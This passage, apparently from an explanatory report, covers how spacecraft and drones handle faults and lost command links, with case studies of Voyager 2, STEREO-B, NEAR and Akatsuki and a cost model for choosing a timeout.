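Because the exponent 0.867 is less than 1, the daily risk is highest just after a safe mode and then declines. This may be because some recoveries leave the underlying problem unsolved, but the same pattern would appear if the database mixed troublesome spacecraft with reliable ones. The model can't distinguish these explanations because it treats all the spacecraft as one group. Spacecraft certainly differ in how often they enter safe mode. At the average rate, Cassini would have entered it about nine times in its first six years at Saturn, but in JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*, the programme manager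 counts only two in slightly more than six years.

Recovery took an average of 56 hours in the same model, and about 72% of recoveries finished within three days. Pujari and colleagues got a better fit by splitting the recoveries into two groups. About 95% took two days on average, and the other 5% clustered around nine days. They are less confident in these durations than in the gaps between events, because some records were poorly documented or relied on subjective judgements.

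Mission planners care about the total time lost, which also includes the delay before anyone notices. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars mission in which the ground made contact every three days. Depending on the model, 99.7% of simulated missions lost no more than 82 to 85 days, or just under 4% of their length. More frequent contact would reduce the loss but require more antenna time and staff.

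Lost time is a particular problem for spacecraft with low-thrust engines, which may have to run for weeks or months at a stretch. If safe mode stops the engine, the spacecraft drifts off its planned path. According to *MASTO* (2026), a paper on trajectory design, planners usually leave slack by scheduling periods of coasting or by assuming the engine will run for less of the time than it could. These methods work but can be too cautious.

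NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode in April 2025 during its 71st close approach to Jupiter. SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reported its recovery on 10 April.

On 21 November 2026, BepiColombo fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury and then passed through a scheduled loss of contact. When the signal returned, controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode for the second time that autumn. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a software glitch had cut short the planned 37-minute burn, which achieved about 77% of the intended change in speed. The spacecraft had still entered orbit, but each circuit took 75 hours instead of the planned 58. ESA's *Latest updates* (2026) explains that by 23 November, engineers had traced the fault and adapted the remaining manoeuvres without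 adding any burns. The designers had made the arrival sequence flexible enough to absorb a short burn.

### Stopping a burn to avoid safe mode

Even a successful safe mode has drawbacks, and sometimes a milder response would be enough. *Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) describes how the controllers of Sentinel-1B, a European radar satellite, added such a response during the satellite's final months.

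The satellite's radar had failed in 2021, and ESA was lowering its orbit so it would eventually burn up in the atmosphere. The team fired four small thrusters together, but they degraded unevenly, and in July 2023 the imbalance twisted the satellite during a burn. Its reaction wheels, which spin faster or slower to keep it pointing the right way, exceeded their speed limit, and the satellite entered safe mode.

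Safe mode kept the satellite stable but left it unable to manoeuvre, so it could not have avoided an object on a collision course. Recovery typically took a full working day and at least four people, who had to fit their commands into passes of about ten minutes.

The team had already designed a way to stop a burn early, for the moment when the fuel ran out. They adapted it to the failing thrusters by adding a second set of limits inside the original ones:

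| Measurement during a burn | New limit: stop the burn | Original limit: enter safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction wheel speed | 250 rad/s | 385 rad/s |
| Pointing error | 0.01 rad (0.6°) | 0.1 rad (5.7°) |
| Error in turning rate | 0.001 rad/s | 0.01 rad/s |

If a reading crosses a new limit, the satellite stops the burn, blocks any further burns in its stored commands and turns off the thrusters. It stays in its normal mode, so it can manoeuvre again once controllers have dealt with the problem. If stopping the burn doesn't help, the original limits still trigger safe mode. When a burn matters more than avoiding safe mode, such as one to dodge debris, operators can turn off the new monitors.

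The team used a simulator to choose the limits. At first, they monitored only wheel speed, which would have prevented the July event. But when they simulated the complete failure of one thruster, the satellite's pointing error put it into safe mode before the wheels reached the new limit. They then added limits on pointing and turning rate, trying a half, a fifth and a tenth of the original values, and only a tenth worked. At that setting, the pointing limit was still about three times the error in a normal burn, and the turning-rate limit was more than five times the error. The team did not simulate two thrusters failing at once, because they had designed the response for a single failure.

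The controllers uploaded the new response in September 2023, and it stopped four burns between October and December. These causes triggered no further safe modes, and after each stop one engineer could clear up in a single pass. Some of the four burns might not have ended in safe mode even without the new response. The satellite crossed the new pointing limit each time, but that limit was a tenth of the old one, and some of the errors might have settled without help. Even so, an unnecessary stop was far less disruptive than a day's recovery. The controllers have since used a very similar approach on Sentinel-1C, launched in December 2024, while moving it into its working orbit.

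## How does a spacecraft respond when commands from Earth stop arriving?

Safe mode relies on people sending commands to restore the spacecraft, so it is of little use if the spacecraft can't receive them.

A spacecraft cannot easily detect that its own receiver has failed. *Voyager Telecommunications*, by Ludwig and Taylor, describes how the two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, monitor their transmitters. The onboard computer measures the radio power at four points and switches to a spare unit if the power drops too low. A similar measurement would not reveal a broken receiver, because a working one picks up just as little when no one is transmitting to it. Designers therefore use a clock to time the gap between commands.

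### The command-loss timer

A command-loss timer is an onboard countdown, usually set to several days, that restarts each time the spacecraft receives a command. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault in the spacecraft's own receiving equipment and starts a recovery routine called the command-loss response.

Ordinary commands therefore serve as heartbeats. When a mission has few commands to send, its controllers must send something else to keep the timer from running out. The Voyager team usually sends each probe a command once a week just to reset the timer. Ludwig and Taylor note that a mistake or a broken station on the ground can stop this command from going out, and the probe then responds as if its own equipment had failed.

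The length of the countdown depends on how many missed commands the team wants to allow for. If controllers send a reset every seven days and want to be able to miss one, the timer has to run for more than 14 days. But if the receiver breaks just after a reset, the spacecraft won't start trying remedies for more than two weeks.

Not every spacecraft has this response. Morgan lists one for Cassini and one for Stardust, a comet probe, but none for CloudSat, a satellite in Earth orbit.

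### Cassini's response

Cassini carried two main computers, spare radio units and three antennas. Its command-loss response worked through different arrangements of this equipment in groups of commands, with a pause after each group:

1. Enter safe mode, point the high-gain antenna at the Sun and set the radios to a known state. Wait 15 hours.
2. Switch to spare radio units, one group of changes at a time. Wait five to seven hours after each group.
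3. Change antennas and the direction the spacecraft faces, with similar waits.
4. Switch to the other main computer.
5. Start again.

A spacecraft at Saturn that has lost track of Earth can point at the Sun, which is much easier to find. Seen from Saturn, Earth is never more than about 6 degrees from the Sun, so a wide-beam antenna pointed at the Sun will also cover Earth.

When a command arrives, the spacecraft stops the response, resets the timer and stays in its current configuration, because switching back to the original equipment could break the link again.

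The order follows JPL's rule of starting with the mildest action. Safe mode interrupts the mission but does not switch any hardware. The long first pause also gives controllers time to correct a false alarm. If they simply have not sent a command, they can see that the spacecraft has entered safe mode and send one before it starts switching radios.

### Why the pauses last for hours

Each new configuration is useful only if a command reaches the spacecraft while that configuration is in place. Suppose a signal takes 80 minutes to travel between Saturn and Earth, and Cassini switches to a spare receiver at 12:00 and waits five hours.

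| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Cassini switches to the spare receiver |
| 13:20 | The first signal sent after the switch reaches Earth |
| 13:50 | Controllers send a command |
| 15:10 | The command reaches Cassini and stops the response |
| 16:30 | Confirmation reaches Earth |
| 17:00 | The pause would have ended |

With a three-hour pause, Cassini would have moved on to its next configuration at 15:00, ten minutes before the command arrived. Even if the spare receiver was working, controllers would not have found out. Controllers who know the timetable can send commands earlier, without waiting for a sign that the spacecraft has switched, but they still need a free antenna with Saturn in view. According to JPL's guide, designers should also allow for the time that equipment takes to warm up.

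A spacecraft with two receivers, three antennas and two computers has 12 ways to receive a command, and pausing six hours to try each one would take three days. Morgan's timeline for Cassini's response runs into a fifth day.

### Why the response repeats

Without an uplink, nobody could turn the command-loss response back on, so it repeats instead of disabling itself.

Trying every configuration again can also help when the fault is outside the spacecraft. If a ground antenna is out of order during the first round, every configuration will fail, even the working ones. A spacecraft that stopped after one round might be left using a broken receiver when the antenna came back into service.

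On the Voyager probes, the response to a loss of commands runs up to four times in a row. It then turns itself off, and a stored programme continues the mission without commands.

### Voyager 2 misses a command

In April 1978, seven months into its flight to Jupiter, Voyager 2 started its command-loss response when its main receiver was still working. At the time, the probe switched to its backup receiver after seven days without a command. If the backup then received nothing for 12 hours, the probe switched back. Morrison and Samz, in *Voyage to Jupiter*, NASA's history of the mission, describe what followed:

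1. On 5 April, the probe switched to the backup receiver. Controllers could not get a command through, because a capacitor in the backup had failed at some earlier time without anyone noticing.
2. The probe switched back to the main receiver, which accepted commands for about 30 minutes. A power surge then apparently blew its fuses, and it never worked again.
3. Controllers had to wait another seven days for the probe to return to the backup. They used the week to develop and rehearse a way of reaching it.
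4. On 13 April, they had 12 hours to get a command through. The tracking station near Madrid sent the first one at about 3:30 a.m. Pacific time, and almost an hour later the probe's reply confirmed that it had worked. Controllers went on to send nine hours of commands.

Ludwig and Taylor date the first switch to 6 April and write that a ground command, not the 12-hour rule, returned the probe to its main receiver. The two accounts agree on the failures and the seven-day wait.

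The first seven days of silence almost certainly had a cause on the ground, because Voyager 2's main receiver worked when the probe switched back to it. Engineers were also dealing that week with Voyager 1, whose camera platform had jammed in February. They moved the platform 88 times on 4 and 5 April to check that it was free, which may be why no one sent Voyager 2 a routine command.

The damage done by the false alarm is harder to judge. The backup's capacitor had already failed before the alarm. The main receiver had an assembly defect, which NASA's *Receiver 1 Power Converter Failure on Voyager 2 (1978)* (1996) attributes to screws that were too long and parts without enough insulating coating. Turning that receiver off and on may have made it fail, though it might have failed later anyway. If it had, the team would have discovered both faults at once, perhaps close to Jupiter.

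The response that started the crisis also ended it, by running again and switching Voyager 2 to its backup receiver. If the response had disabled itself after one run, the spacecraft would have stayed on the failed receiver, where no command could have reached it to make the switch.

Voyager 2's first action was to change hardware. A first step like Cassini's might have prevented the crisis. If Voyager 2 had entered safe mode and waited 15 hours, controllers would probably have noticed the switch to safe mode and sent a command while the main receiver was still on.

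Voyager 2 has depended on the damaged backup ever since. A healthy Voyager receiver can follow a signal across about 100,000 Hz, but the backup's range is only about 100 Hz. The Doppler effect from Earth's rotation alone can shift the signal by more than 2,000 Hz during a tracking session, so the ground station adjusts its transmission to keep the frequency reaching the probe nearly constant.

That frequency also shifts by about 100 Hz for every quarter of a degree change in the receiver's temperature. About twice a week, controllers sweep a signal across the likely range and check the returned data for the frequency where reception was strongest. After any change on board that alters the temperature, they may wait up to three days for it to settle before sending commands. Each wait uses up some of the time before the command-loss timer expires.

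### STEREO-B fails after a planned reset

NASA launched its two STEREO probes in 2006 to observe the Sun, one ahead of Earth in its orbit and the other behind. By 2014, both had reached the far side of the Sun, where solar interference would soon block all radio contact for months. Each probe had a command-loss timer that expired after three days without a command. The whole spacecraft then reset itself, in case that fixed whatever was blocking commands.

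Engineers could not change the three-day setting, so each probe would reset over 30 times in more than three months of silence, even if nothing was wrong. NASA decided to test the resets while it could still talk to the probes, and the leading one, STEREO-A, passed.

The test on STEREO-B began on 27 September 2014. NASA's *STEREO MOC Status Report* (2014), the control team's weekly log, records that controllers sent no commands so that the timer would expire. The timer expired on 1 October at 17:50 UTC, and the probe reset on schedule. Controllers then picked up a weak signal that soon faded.

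Cowing (2014), in *Loss of Contact with STEREO Behind*, reproduces NASA's account of the evidence. The last data before the reset showed no problem. Only three packets of data could be recovered afterwards, but they pointed to two failures in the system that controlled the probe's orientation:

- The star tracker, a camera that works out the probe's orientation from the stars, had not found its guide stars. This had happened before, and after another reset three days earlier it had taken 12 minutes. Without the star tracker, the probe could not keep its high-gain antenna pointed at Earth.
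- The probe had turned on its gyroscopes to measure its rotation instead. One of them had failed and was sending false readings.

In November 2014, NASA did not know what the probe had done next. If the software had recognised the bad readings, it would have switched to simple Sun sensors, which should have kept the solar panels in sunlight. If it had not, the probe might have fired its thrusters to stop a rotation that did not exist, and so started spinning. The panels could then have lost sunlight, and the batteries could have run down.

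The gyroscopes were normally off at this stage of the mission, so a fault in them could easily go unnoticed until the probe needed them. STEREO-B didn't need them before the reset because its star tracker was working. The reset interrupted the star tracker and made the probe rely on the gyroscopes, which had failed.

JPL's rule is that a false alarm must not endanger the spacecraft. The reset was a poor choice under that rule because the routine would run dozens of times on a healthy probe. A restart can clear a software error, but it also shuts down all the working systems, all of which must then start again.

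The test was still reasonable. Without it, STEREO-B would have gone through the same reset repeatedly behind the Sun, with nobody listening. Because controllers were watching, they received the three packets from which they learned where to look. STEREO-A's success was weak evidence about STEREO-B, since identical parts can wear out at different times.

### A timer that complicates the rescue

After losing contact with STEREO-B, controllers could send commands that might fix the fault directly, or stay silent until the timer expired and triggered another reset, which might also bring the probe back. They could not do both, because any command the probe received would restart the three-day countdown.

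The operators alternated between sending commands and waiting for the probe to reset. After giving it time for a second reset, they transmitted commands repeatedly on 5 October without knowing whether it could receive them, and declared a spacecraft emergency that evening to get time on the largest antennas. A later log from NASA (2014) shows that they then stopped for three days to allow another reset and resumed on 13 October. To cover several possible causes, they sent some commands to help the star tracker, some to turn the transmitter back on and others to disable the failed gyroscope unit.

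NASA had one encouraging precedent in SOHO, a joint solar observatory mission with Europe. In 1998, SOHO ended up spinning with its solar panels facing away from the Sun. As it moved along its orbit, sunlight gradually reached the panels again, and the team recovered the spacecraft.

NASA regained contact with STEREO-B in August 2016, after 22 months, according to The Watchers (2016). Controllers monitored the signal for several hours to work out how the probe was moving, then turned off the transmitter's high voltage to save the battery, as SpaceWar's *NASA Establishes Contact With STEREO Mission* reports. NASA lost contact again the following month and ended its regular attempts to restore it in 2018.

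### Setting the timer for a planned silence

If controllers can change the timer, they can lengthen it before the silence begins, which is simpler than the option available to STEREO. JPL's guide recommends that controllers be able to change, without rewriting the software, any fault-protection setting likely to need adjusting during a mission.

Lengthening the timer usually does little harm in this situation. Suppose a spacecraft will be behind the Sun for 100 days and its receiver fails on day 10. A three-day timer would start the search for a working receiver on about day 13, but nobody could use the restored link until day 100. A 105-day timer that started when contact ended would begin the search five days after the spacecraft reappeared, so the mission would lose a few days at most. If the receiver had not failed, a command arriving in those five days would keep the spacecraft from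 switching equipment unnecessarily.

This reasoning applies only to faults that can wait. If the antenna has drifted because the spacecraft is losing control of its orientation, other fault protection has to deal with that well before day 100. The team must also shorten the timer afterwards, or the next real failure will go untreated for months.

Commands can also stop arriving because a ground station is closed. Voyager 2 is so far south that only the tracking complex near Canberra, Australia, can reach it, and commands require the complex's single 70-metre dish. NASA closed that dish for upgrades for about 11 months from March 2020, which ruled out the usual weekly reset of the countdown. Ludwig and Taylor describe the countdown as a value in the flight software, so a team can lengthen it before a planned closure. If the team left it at a week or two, Voyager 2 would start switching between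 its damaged receiver and its dead one while the dish was closed.

The STEREO team also had to keep the probes' main antennas from overheating. As the probes neared the Sun in Earth's sky, pointing an antenna at Earth would have aimed it almost at the Sun, so the team pointed it slightly away and used a weaker side beam. In the test on STEREO-B, this still delivered 633 bits per second for about eight minutes in each rotation of the probe. Using the side beam kept some contact going for longer and shortened the period in which the timer would run out.

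### Voyager 2 turns away from Earth

On 21 July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 planned commands that mistakenly turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The probe was 19.9 billion kilometres away, so a signal took more than 18 hours to reach it. NASA said the probe could neither receive commands nor get its data back to Earth, in a statement quoted in Behind the Black's *Contact lost with Voyager 2, hopefully temporarily*.

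A small pointing error was enough to cut contact because Voyager 2 no longer has a usable wide-beam antenna. Its low-gain antenna was available for emergencies until the 1980s, when the probe got too far away for it to work. Contact now depends on pointing the main dish accurately.

The command-loss response was poorly suited to this fault because it works by replacing hardware. The receiver was no worse than it had been for 45 years, and a different one behind the same misdirected antenna would have had the same trouble.

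Voyager 2 had a more suitable fallback. It is programmed to reset its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and the next reset was due in mid-October. When its interstellar mission began in 1990, controllers stored on board a table of pointing directions meant to last until 2025, so the probe could find Earth without new instructions. The reset runs on a calendar, so it doesn't depend on software detecting a problem.

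*NASA listens for Voyager 2 spacecraft after wrong command cuts contact* (Dunn, 2023) reported that the large dish at Canberra was searching for stray signals from Voyager 2, although it was unlikely to find any. A command sent from Earth had a better chance of getting through. Voyager 2 transmits at about four times the frequency at which it receives, so its transmitting beam is about four times narrower. A 2-degree pointing error therefore weakens the downlink far more than the uplink, and a powerful signal from Earth might still reach the spacecraft at the edge of its receiving beam.

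In early August, a high-power command from Canberra got through, and the probe turned its antenna back to Earth about ten weeks before the scheduled reset. If the command had failed, the mission would have lost nearly three months of data but would probably have regained contact in October. If the probe's receiver had been broken, the reset would still have turned the antenna back to Earth and the probe would have resumed sending data, but controllers could not have commanded it.

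## How do designers choose between waiting, carrying on and stopping?

When something breaks, a fail-safe design stops what the craft is doing and puts it in a safe state. A fail-operational design keeps the craft working, usually by switching to a spare part. Hogan (2009) counts either outcome as success in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, a handbook for uncrewed satellites in Earth orbit. The handbook asks designers to decide early which faults a satellite must handle by itself and what it must still be able to do afterwards. Carrying on needs more spare equipment and software, and the extra complexity can cause new faults.

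Many craft carry on after some faults and stop after others. For example, if a satellite's motion sensor outputs only zeros, the software can switch to a spare sensor and continue, and use safe mode only for faults that a spare cannot fix.

A fail-safe design works only if the craft has a safe state to go to, as a probe does while coasting between planets. A probe that must brake within minutes to enter orbit has no such state, because it will fly past the planet if it stops to wait for help.

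### Sequences that must finish

JPL therefore treats critical sequences differently from ordinary ones. Its rules also depend on whether the fault, or the response to it, would interfere with the commands that are running. Morgan sets them out as follows:

| | The fault does not interfere | The fault interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequence | The response can run alongside the sequence | If the response cancels the sequence, the spacecraft does not restart it |
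| Critical sequence | The response can run alongside the sequence | The sequence waits for the response to end, then continues |

During a critical event, a spacecraft's response to a fault must let the event finish as planned and on time. Until the event is over, finishing it takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. Operators can also turn off a monitor during an event when its response would be inappropriate.

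Morgan took these rules from the requirements for Cassini, which had to fire its engine on arrival at Saturn in 2004 to enter orbit. A short in one of its generators would normally have made Cassini cancel its stored commands and wait in safe mode. During the burn, the rules required the critical sequence to wait only until the spacecraft had finished responding to the fault, and then to continue. Cassini was too far from Earth for controllers to make that decision in time.

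It made sense to rank safety second, because a healthy Cassini on its way out of the solar system would have been of little use to scientists studying Saturn. The risk of carrying on is that an undiagnosed fault gets worse. Pausing is also risky, because the planet's gravity keeps changing the spacecraft's path while the engine is off. Designers therefore need fault responses that finish quickly and sequences that can resume.

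The rules leave designers to decide which readings are serious enough to stop an engine. On two missions, software made that decision during a burn.

### NEAR stops a healthy engine

On 20 December 1998, NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft, or NEAR, was approaching the asteroid Eros. It was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes, the first and largest of four burns to match the asteroid's speed. The onboard software stopped the engine within a fraction of a second.

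The software was checking for sideways acceleration, a sign that the engine was pushing in the wrong direction. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the review board's report, found that the limit of 0.10 m/s² was too low, because the engine's normal start-up jolt probably exceeded 0.15 m/s². The software averaged only four readings, covering 0.04 seconds, so it did little to filter out a brief jolt.

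The engine had fired once before, in July 1997, with a similar jolt. Santo (2002), in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*, explains that the jolt stayed under the limit that time and that the team attributed it to measurement error. The spacecraft was about 10% heavier then, so the same push moved it less. Santo considers it luck that the first burn did not stop too.

The stop should have cost little. Eros has weak gravity, so NEAR could try again, and controllers had already loaded a backup burn for the next day. But the commands that ran after the stop lacked one that returned control of the spacecraft's orientation from its thrusters to its reaction wheels. The review board reconstructed what followed:

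1. The thrusters started turning NEAR towards the Sun. After 24 seconds, the stored commands cut their power, and the wheels could not stop the turn quickly enough. NEAR swung past the Sun, and Earth lost its signal 37 seconds after the burn began.
2. About 38 minutes later, the software fired the thrusters to remove the excess rotation. When it finished, the thrusters still had power for a few seconds. Because of the missing command, the software used them to turn back towards the Sun, which added rotation again.
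3. The software switched to a backup control unit, which should have solved the problem but did not. Over the next several hours, it kept firing the thrusters and changing units.
4. The solar panels spent long enough out of the sunlight for the voltage to drop. The data recorders shut down and lost their contents.

Contact returned after 27 hours. NEAR was stable, with its panels facing the Sun and its battery full, but it had used 29 kg of fuel. It flew past Eros on 23 December and took more than 1,000 pictures. On 3 January, the main engine burned for 24 minutes without trouble. NEAR entered orbit on 14 February 2000, 13 months late and with little or no spare fuel.

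There is no evidence that the stop saved the spacecraft. The engine was healthy, and the board found no evidence that a hardware fault had contributed. It concluded that if the command had not been missing, NEAR could probably have recovered in time for a backup burn and entered orbit in January 1999. Most of the harm therefore came from the faulty transition to the safe state rather than from the decision to stop.

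The team could have found that mistake before the burn. It had run the planned burn on its most realistic simulator, but not an aborted one. When engineers simulated aborts afterwards, every run showed the effect of the missing command. However, more than 128 simulations reproduced only about the first 47 minutes of the real event. The board found 17 software and data errors, some of which could have prolonged the recovery, but it could not fully explain why NEAR took so long to settle.

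### Akatsuki stops a broken engine

Japan's Akatsuki probe reached Venus on 7 December 2010 and began a 12-minute burn to enter orbit. Less than two minutes later, it passed behind the planet, so controllers had no signal when the engine failed.

*Return to Venus of the Japanese Venus Climate Orbiter AKATSUKI* (Nakamura, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2017) traces the failure to a valve between the helium tank and the fuel tank. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had mixed during the journey and formed salt, which blocked the valve, so the helium could not push enough fuel into the engine. With too little fuel for the amount of oxidiser, the engine ran too hot and broke at its throat, the narrow part where the gas leaves the combustion chamber.

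Lorenz's *Back from the brink* reconstructs the failure from data the probe recorded behind Venus, and The Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update* gives the times of the onboard responses.

| Seconds after the burn began | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The engine starts normally, and the fuel pressure begins to fall |
| 152 | Thrust drops sharply and the probe starts to spin |
| 158 | The software closes the oxidiser valve, which stops the engine |
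| 375 | The probe enters its safe state |
| 720 | The burn would have ended |

Part of the nozzle had probably broken off, so the remaining thrust pushed partly sideways. Within a few seconds the probe was turning at about 12 degrees per second, which triggered the stop. NEAR's engineers had set their limit on sideways acceleration to catch this type of failure.

Akatsuki missed Venus and went into orbit around the Sun. In September 2011, the team tested the main engine and got only about a tenth of the thrust it expected. The team gave up on the engine, dumped 65 kg of oxidiser to make the probe lighter, and planned a second attempt with the small thrusters that normally control orientation. During the wait, Akatsuki passed close enough to the Sun that sunlight was 38% stronger than the maximum its designers had expected in orbit around Venus.

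On 7 December 2015, four of the small thrusters fired for about 20 minutes and put Akatsuki into orbit around Venus. After a later adjustment, the orbit reached as far as about 360,000 km from the planet, compared with 80,000 km in the original plan.

The engine broke before the stop, so the stop did not cause the missed orbit. More than nine minutes of the burn remained, but the thrust had fallen by almost half and the probe was turning once every 30 seconds, so any further thrust would have pointed in constantly changing directions. The stop did save fuel. Lorenz explains that the main engine and the small thrusters shared one supply of hydrazine, which the probe needed to enter orbit in 2015. The stop therefore probably saved the mission, although neither Lorenz nor Nakamura and colleagues draw that conclusion.

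An earlier stop might have saved the engine as well. The fuel pressure had been falling for two and a half minutes before the break, and the engine had fired safely for 13 seconds in June. But stopping for low pressure would still have meant missing Venus unless the software could restart the engine soon afterwards. Lorenz notes that a longer burn can sometimes make up for a weak engine, so designers also have a reason not to stop a burn just because the thrust is falling. Once Akatsuki was spinning, however, a longer burn could not help. JPL's rule that a critical event comes before safety makes sense only while the spacecraft can still complete the event.

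### Voyager's programme for a mission without commands

After 1978, Voyager 2 had only a damaged receiver left, so the team had to plan for permanently losing the ability to send it commands. Engineers stored a programme on board, the Backup Mission Load, that would continue the mission without commands from Earth. After the Jupiter flyby in 1979, they replaced it with a version that included observations at Saturn and at Uranus, which the spacecraft would not reach until 1986.

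Voyager 1 later received a similar programme. According to Matsumoto (2016), in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, neither probe had ever needed it by 2016. *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, a 1997 page from the Voyager project, describes how it would take over:

1. Six weeks after the last command, the command-loss timer expires and the probe starts trying its spare equipment.
2. Two weeks later, it cancels future calibration manoeuvres, some of which would need new settings from the ground. It also fixes the data rate at 160 bits per second. If the probe is still running a temporary set of commands, it waits until a day after they end.
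3. Almost 30 weeks after the last command, when four rounds of trying its equipment have failed, it turns off the ultraviolet instrument and the heaters on its camera platform. It then prepares two particle instruments and its radio for long-term use.

The probe would then continue collecting data, following a routine that repeats every year. It would keep its antenna pointed at Earth using the stored table of directions, which the team extended in 2009 to last until 2030.

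The programme starts in stages because a long silence may still have a temporary cause. Cancelling a calibration does little harm if contact returns, so the probe does that early, but it waits months longer before turning off an instrument. The team also limits what the programme does, since nobody could correct a mistake in it.

The programme has to change as the probes age. Their generators lose about 4 watts a year. In 2016 Voyager 1 produced 252 watts and needed about 200 to run without any science instruments, so at that rate it would have no power left for the instruments by about 2029. Matsumoto describes plans to add a dated list of what to turn off as power falls, generally starting with the heaters. The team can revise the list only while the probes still receive commands.

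With a working uplink, engineers can also find solutions that nobody stored in advance. *NASA Engineers Help Prolong Voyager 2's Science Mission* (NASA JPL, 2026) reports that they kept three instruments running by switching from some powered devices to others that use less electricity. A probe running on its stored programme could only have followed its shutdown list. Voyager 1 was also still operating that autumn, after a brief communications pause (NASA JPL, *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*, 2026).

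Distance has also changed what the Voyagers do when a computer error occurs. During the planetary flybys, the error routine stopped the stored activities and waited for people on the ground. Matsumoto explains that this became impractical as signals took longer to travel and antenna time became scarcer. In 1995, engineers developed a software change that restarts some critical functions automatically. It first ran in 2014, when one of Voyager 1's processors hit an error, and it worked as designed.

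This is an exception to JPL's usual caution about restarting. A newly launched probe loses little by waiting a day for expert help. For an old probe far from Earth, help may take weeks, and the routine measurements are familiar and carry little risk.

### A model of the timeout

Designers have to choose how long a craft should wait for its link to return before it does something disruptive, such as abandoning a delivery. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the main considerations interact.

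Suppose the link has just failed. The outage is permanent with probability $q$. Otherwise, its length is exponentially distributed with mean $m$ seconds, so the chance that a temporary outage ends in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. Each second of waiting adds a loss of $d$. If the link has not returned after $T$ seconds, the craft acts, which adds a one-time loss of $A$.

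If the outage is permanent, the craft waits the full $T$ seconds and then acts, at a total cost of $dT + A$. If it is temporary, the craft waits an average of $m(1-e^{-T/m})$ seconds, and the chance that it acts before the link returns is $e^{-T/m}$. The expected cost is therefore

$$C(T) = q(dT + A) + (1-q)\left[dm(1-e^{-T/m}) + Ae^{-T/m}\right].$$

To find the cheapest timeout, differentiate with respect to $T$:

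$$C'(T) = qd - (1-q)\left(\frac{A}{m} - d\right)e^{-T/m}.$$

Setting this to zero and solving for $T$ gives

$$T^* = m\ln\left[\frac{(1-q)(A/m-d)}{dq}\right].$$

If $A/m \leq d$, or if the formula gives zero or a negative number, every second of waiting raises the expected loss, so the craft should act at once.

Suppose temporary outages last 20 seconds on average, acting carries a penalty of 100, and each second of waiting carries a penalty of 1. The best timeout is about 87 seconds if 5% of outages are permanent, and about 28 seconds if half are. The table gives the expected penalty for each choice.

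| Share of outages that are permanent | Act at once | Wait up to 28 seconds | Wait up to 87 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 44 | 29 |
| 50% | 100 | 84 | 104 |

A timeout that suits a reliable link can therefore be worse than no timeout at all on a link that often fails for good.

The longer the silence lasts, the more likely the outage is permanent. The craft should act when that probability reaches $1 - dm/A$, which is 80% with these values. If 5% of outages are permanent, that takes 87 seconds of silence. If half are, it takes 28 seconds, and if 80% are, the craft should act immediately.

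The best timeout changes fairly slowly with the penalty for acting. With 5% of outages permanent, doubling that penalty to 200 lengthens the timeout only from 87 to about 103 seconds. An action with a smaller penalty justifies a shorter wait, which is one reason to begin with a mild step, as Cassini's command-loss response did. As the penalty for waiting approaches zero, the best timeout grows without limit. An operator who exempts PX4's mission mode from its link-loss failsafes is in effect assuming that the penalty for waiting is zero.

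A real craft differs from the model in several ways. Each extra second of waiting rarely does the same harm. A drone hovering with a full battery loses little by waiting another ten seconds, but the same wait could cause a crash when the battery is nearly empty. Some temporary outages also end predictably. If a hill is blocking the signal, the operator may know where on the route the signal will return. The action itself may restore the link or be reversible, and either would make acting early more attractive.

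The model also assumes that the designer knows how often outages are permanent. A designer who counted only broken receivers, and ignored mistakes on the ground like the one that probably set off Voyager 2's false alarm, would expect far too many permanent failures and set the timeout too short. If someone jams the link to make a drone land, past outages may be useless for predicting how long the outage will last.

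Finally, designers may leave harm to other people out of $A$ and $d$. A delivery company might count the lost parcel and the wasted battery but not the danger to people under the drone's route home. Including that danger could lengthen or shorten the timeout, depending on whether the drone puts more people at risk while it waits or after it acts. The model also leaves out the value of predictability. A standard decision time like the one in ICAO's working paper may not be the best for any particular flight, but air traffic controllers can plan around it.

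## When should a craft end its own operation?

A craft that waits for its link can put other people at risk. Suppose a drone 120 metres up loses its link and its position estimate, then descends at 1.5 metres per second in a wind of 5 metres per second. It drifts about 400 metres before landing, and nobody can choose what it lands on. A satellite that no longer responds to commands may keep transmitting on frequencies that other satellites use, and its operator can't move it off a collision course.

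In these cases, the craft may do less harm by ending its own operation, usually after milder steps have failed. A drone can stop its motors, open a parachute or dive into the ground. A satellite can turn off its transmitter or leave its orbit.

### Four steps for a drone over a city

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, set out four steps for an imagined drone that delivers defibrillators. It weighs 7 kg, is about a metre across and flies 120 metres above a city, beyond its pilot's sight. Each step has its own condition:

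1. The drone hovers if an outside service, such as its communication link, is temporarily unavailable.
2. It returns to base if the link is permanently unavailable, or if something on board has failed but it can still navigate.
3. It makes an emergency landing if it can't navigate but can still control its path. This mainly covers the loss of both its position and its link.
4. It terminates the flight if it can neither keep flying nor make a safe emergency landing. It stops its motors and opens a parachute.

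In practice, a timeout has to separate the first two steps.

If the parachute failed, the drone would hit the ground at about 175 km/h, ignoring air resistance. But a working parachute does not remove the worst danger. Guerin and colleagues rate outcomes from 1 (no effect) to 5 (several deaths). Hitting people on the ground rates 4, and a parachute can reduce that to 2. Causing a road accident rates 5 with or without a parachute, because a drone that lands gently on a busy road can still cause a fatal crash.

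The wind also moves a drone under a parachute. A drone descending at 5 metres per second takes 24 seconds to come down from 120 metres, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it about 190 metres in that time. A drone that ends its flight over a park may land on the road next to the park. Guerin and colleagues therefore want landing sites to be far enough from roads to allow for normal parachute drift.

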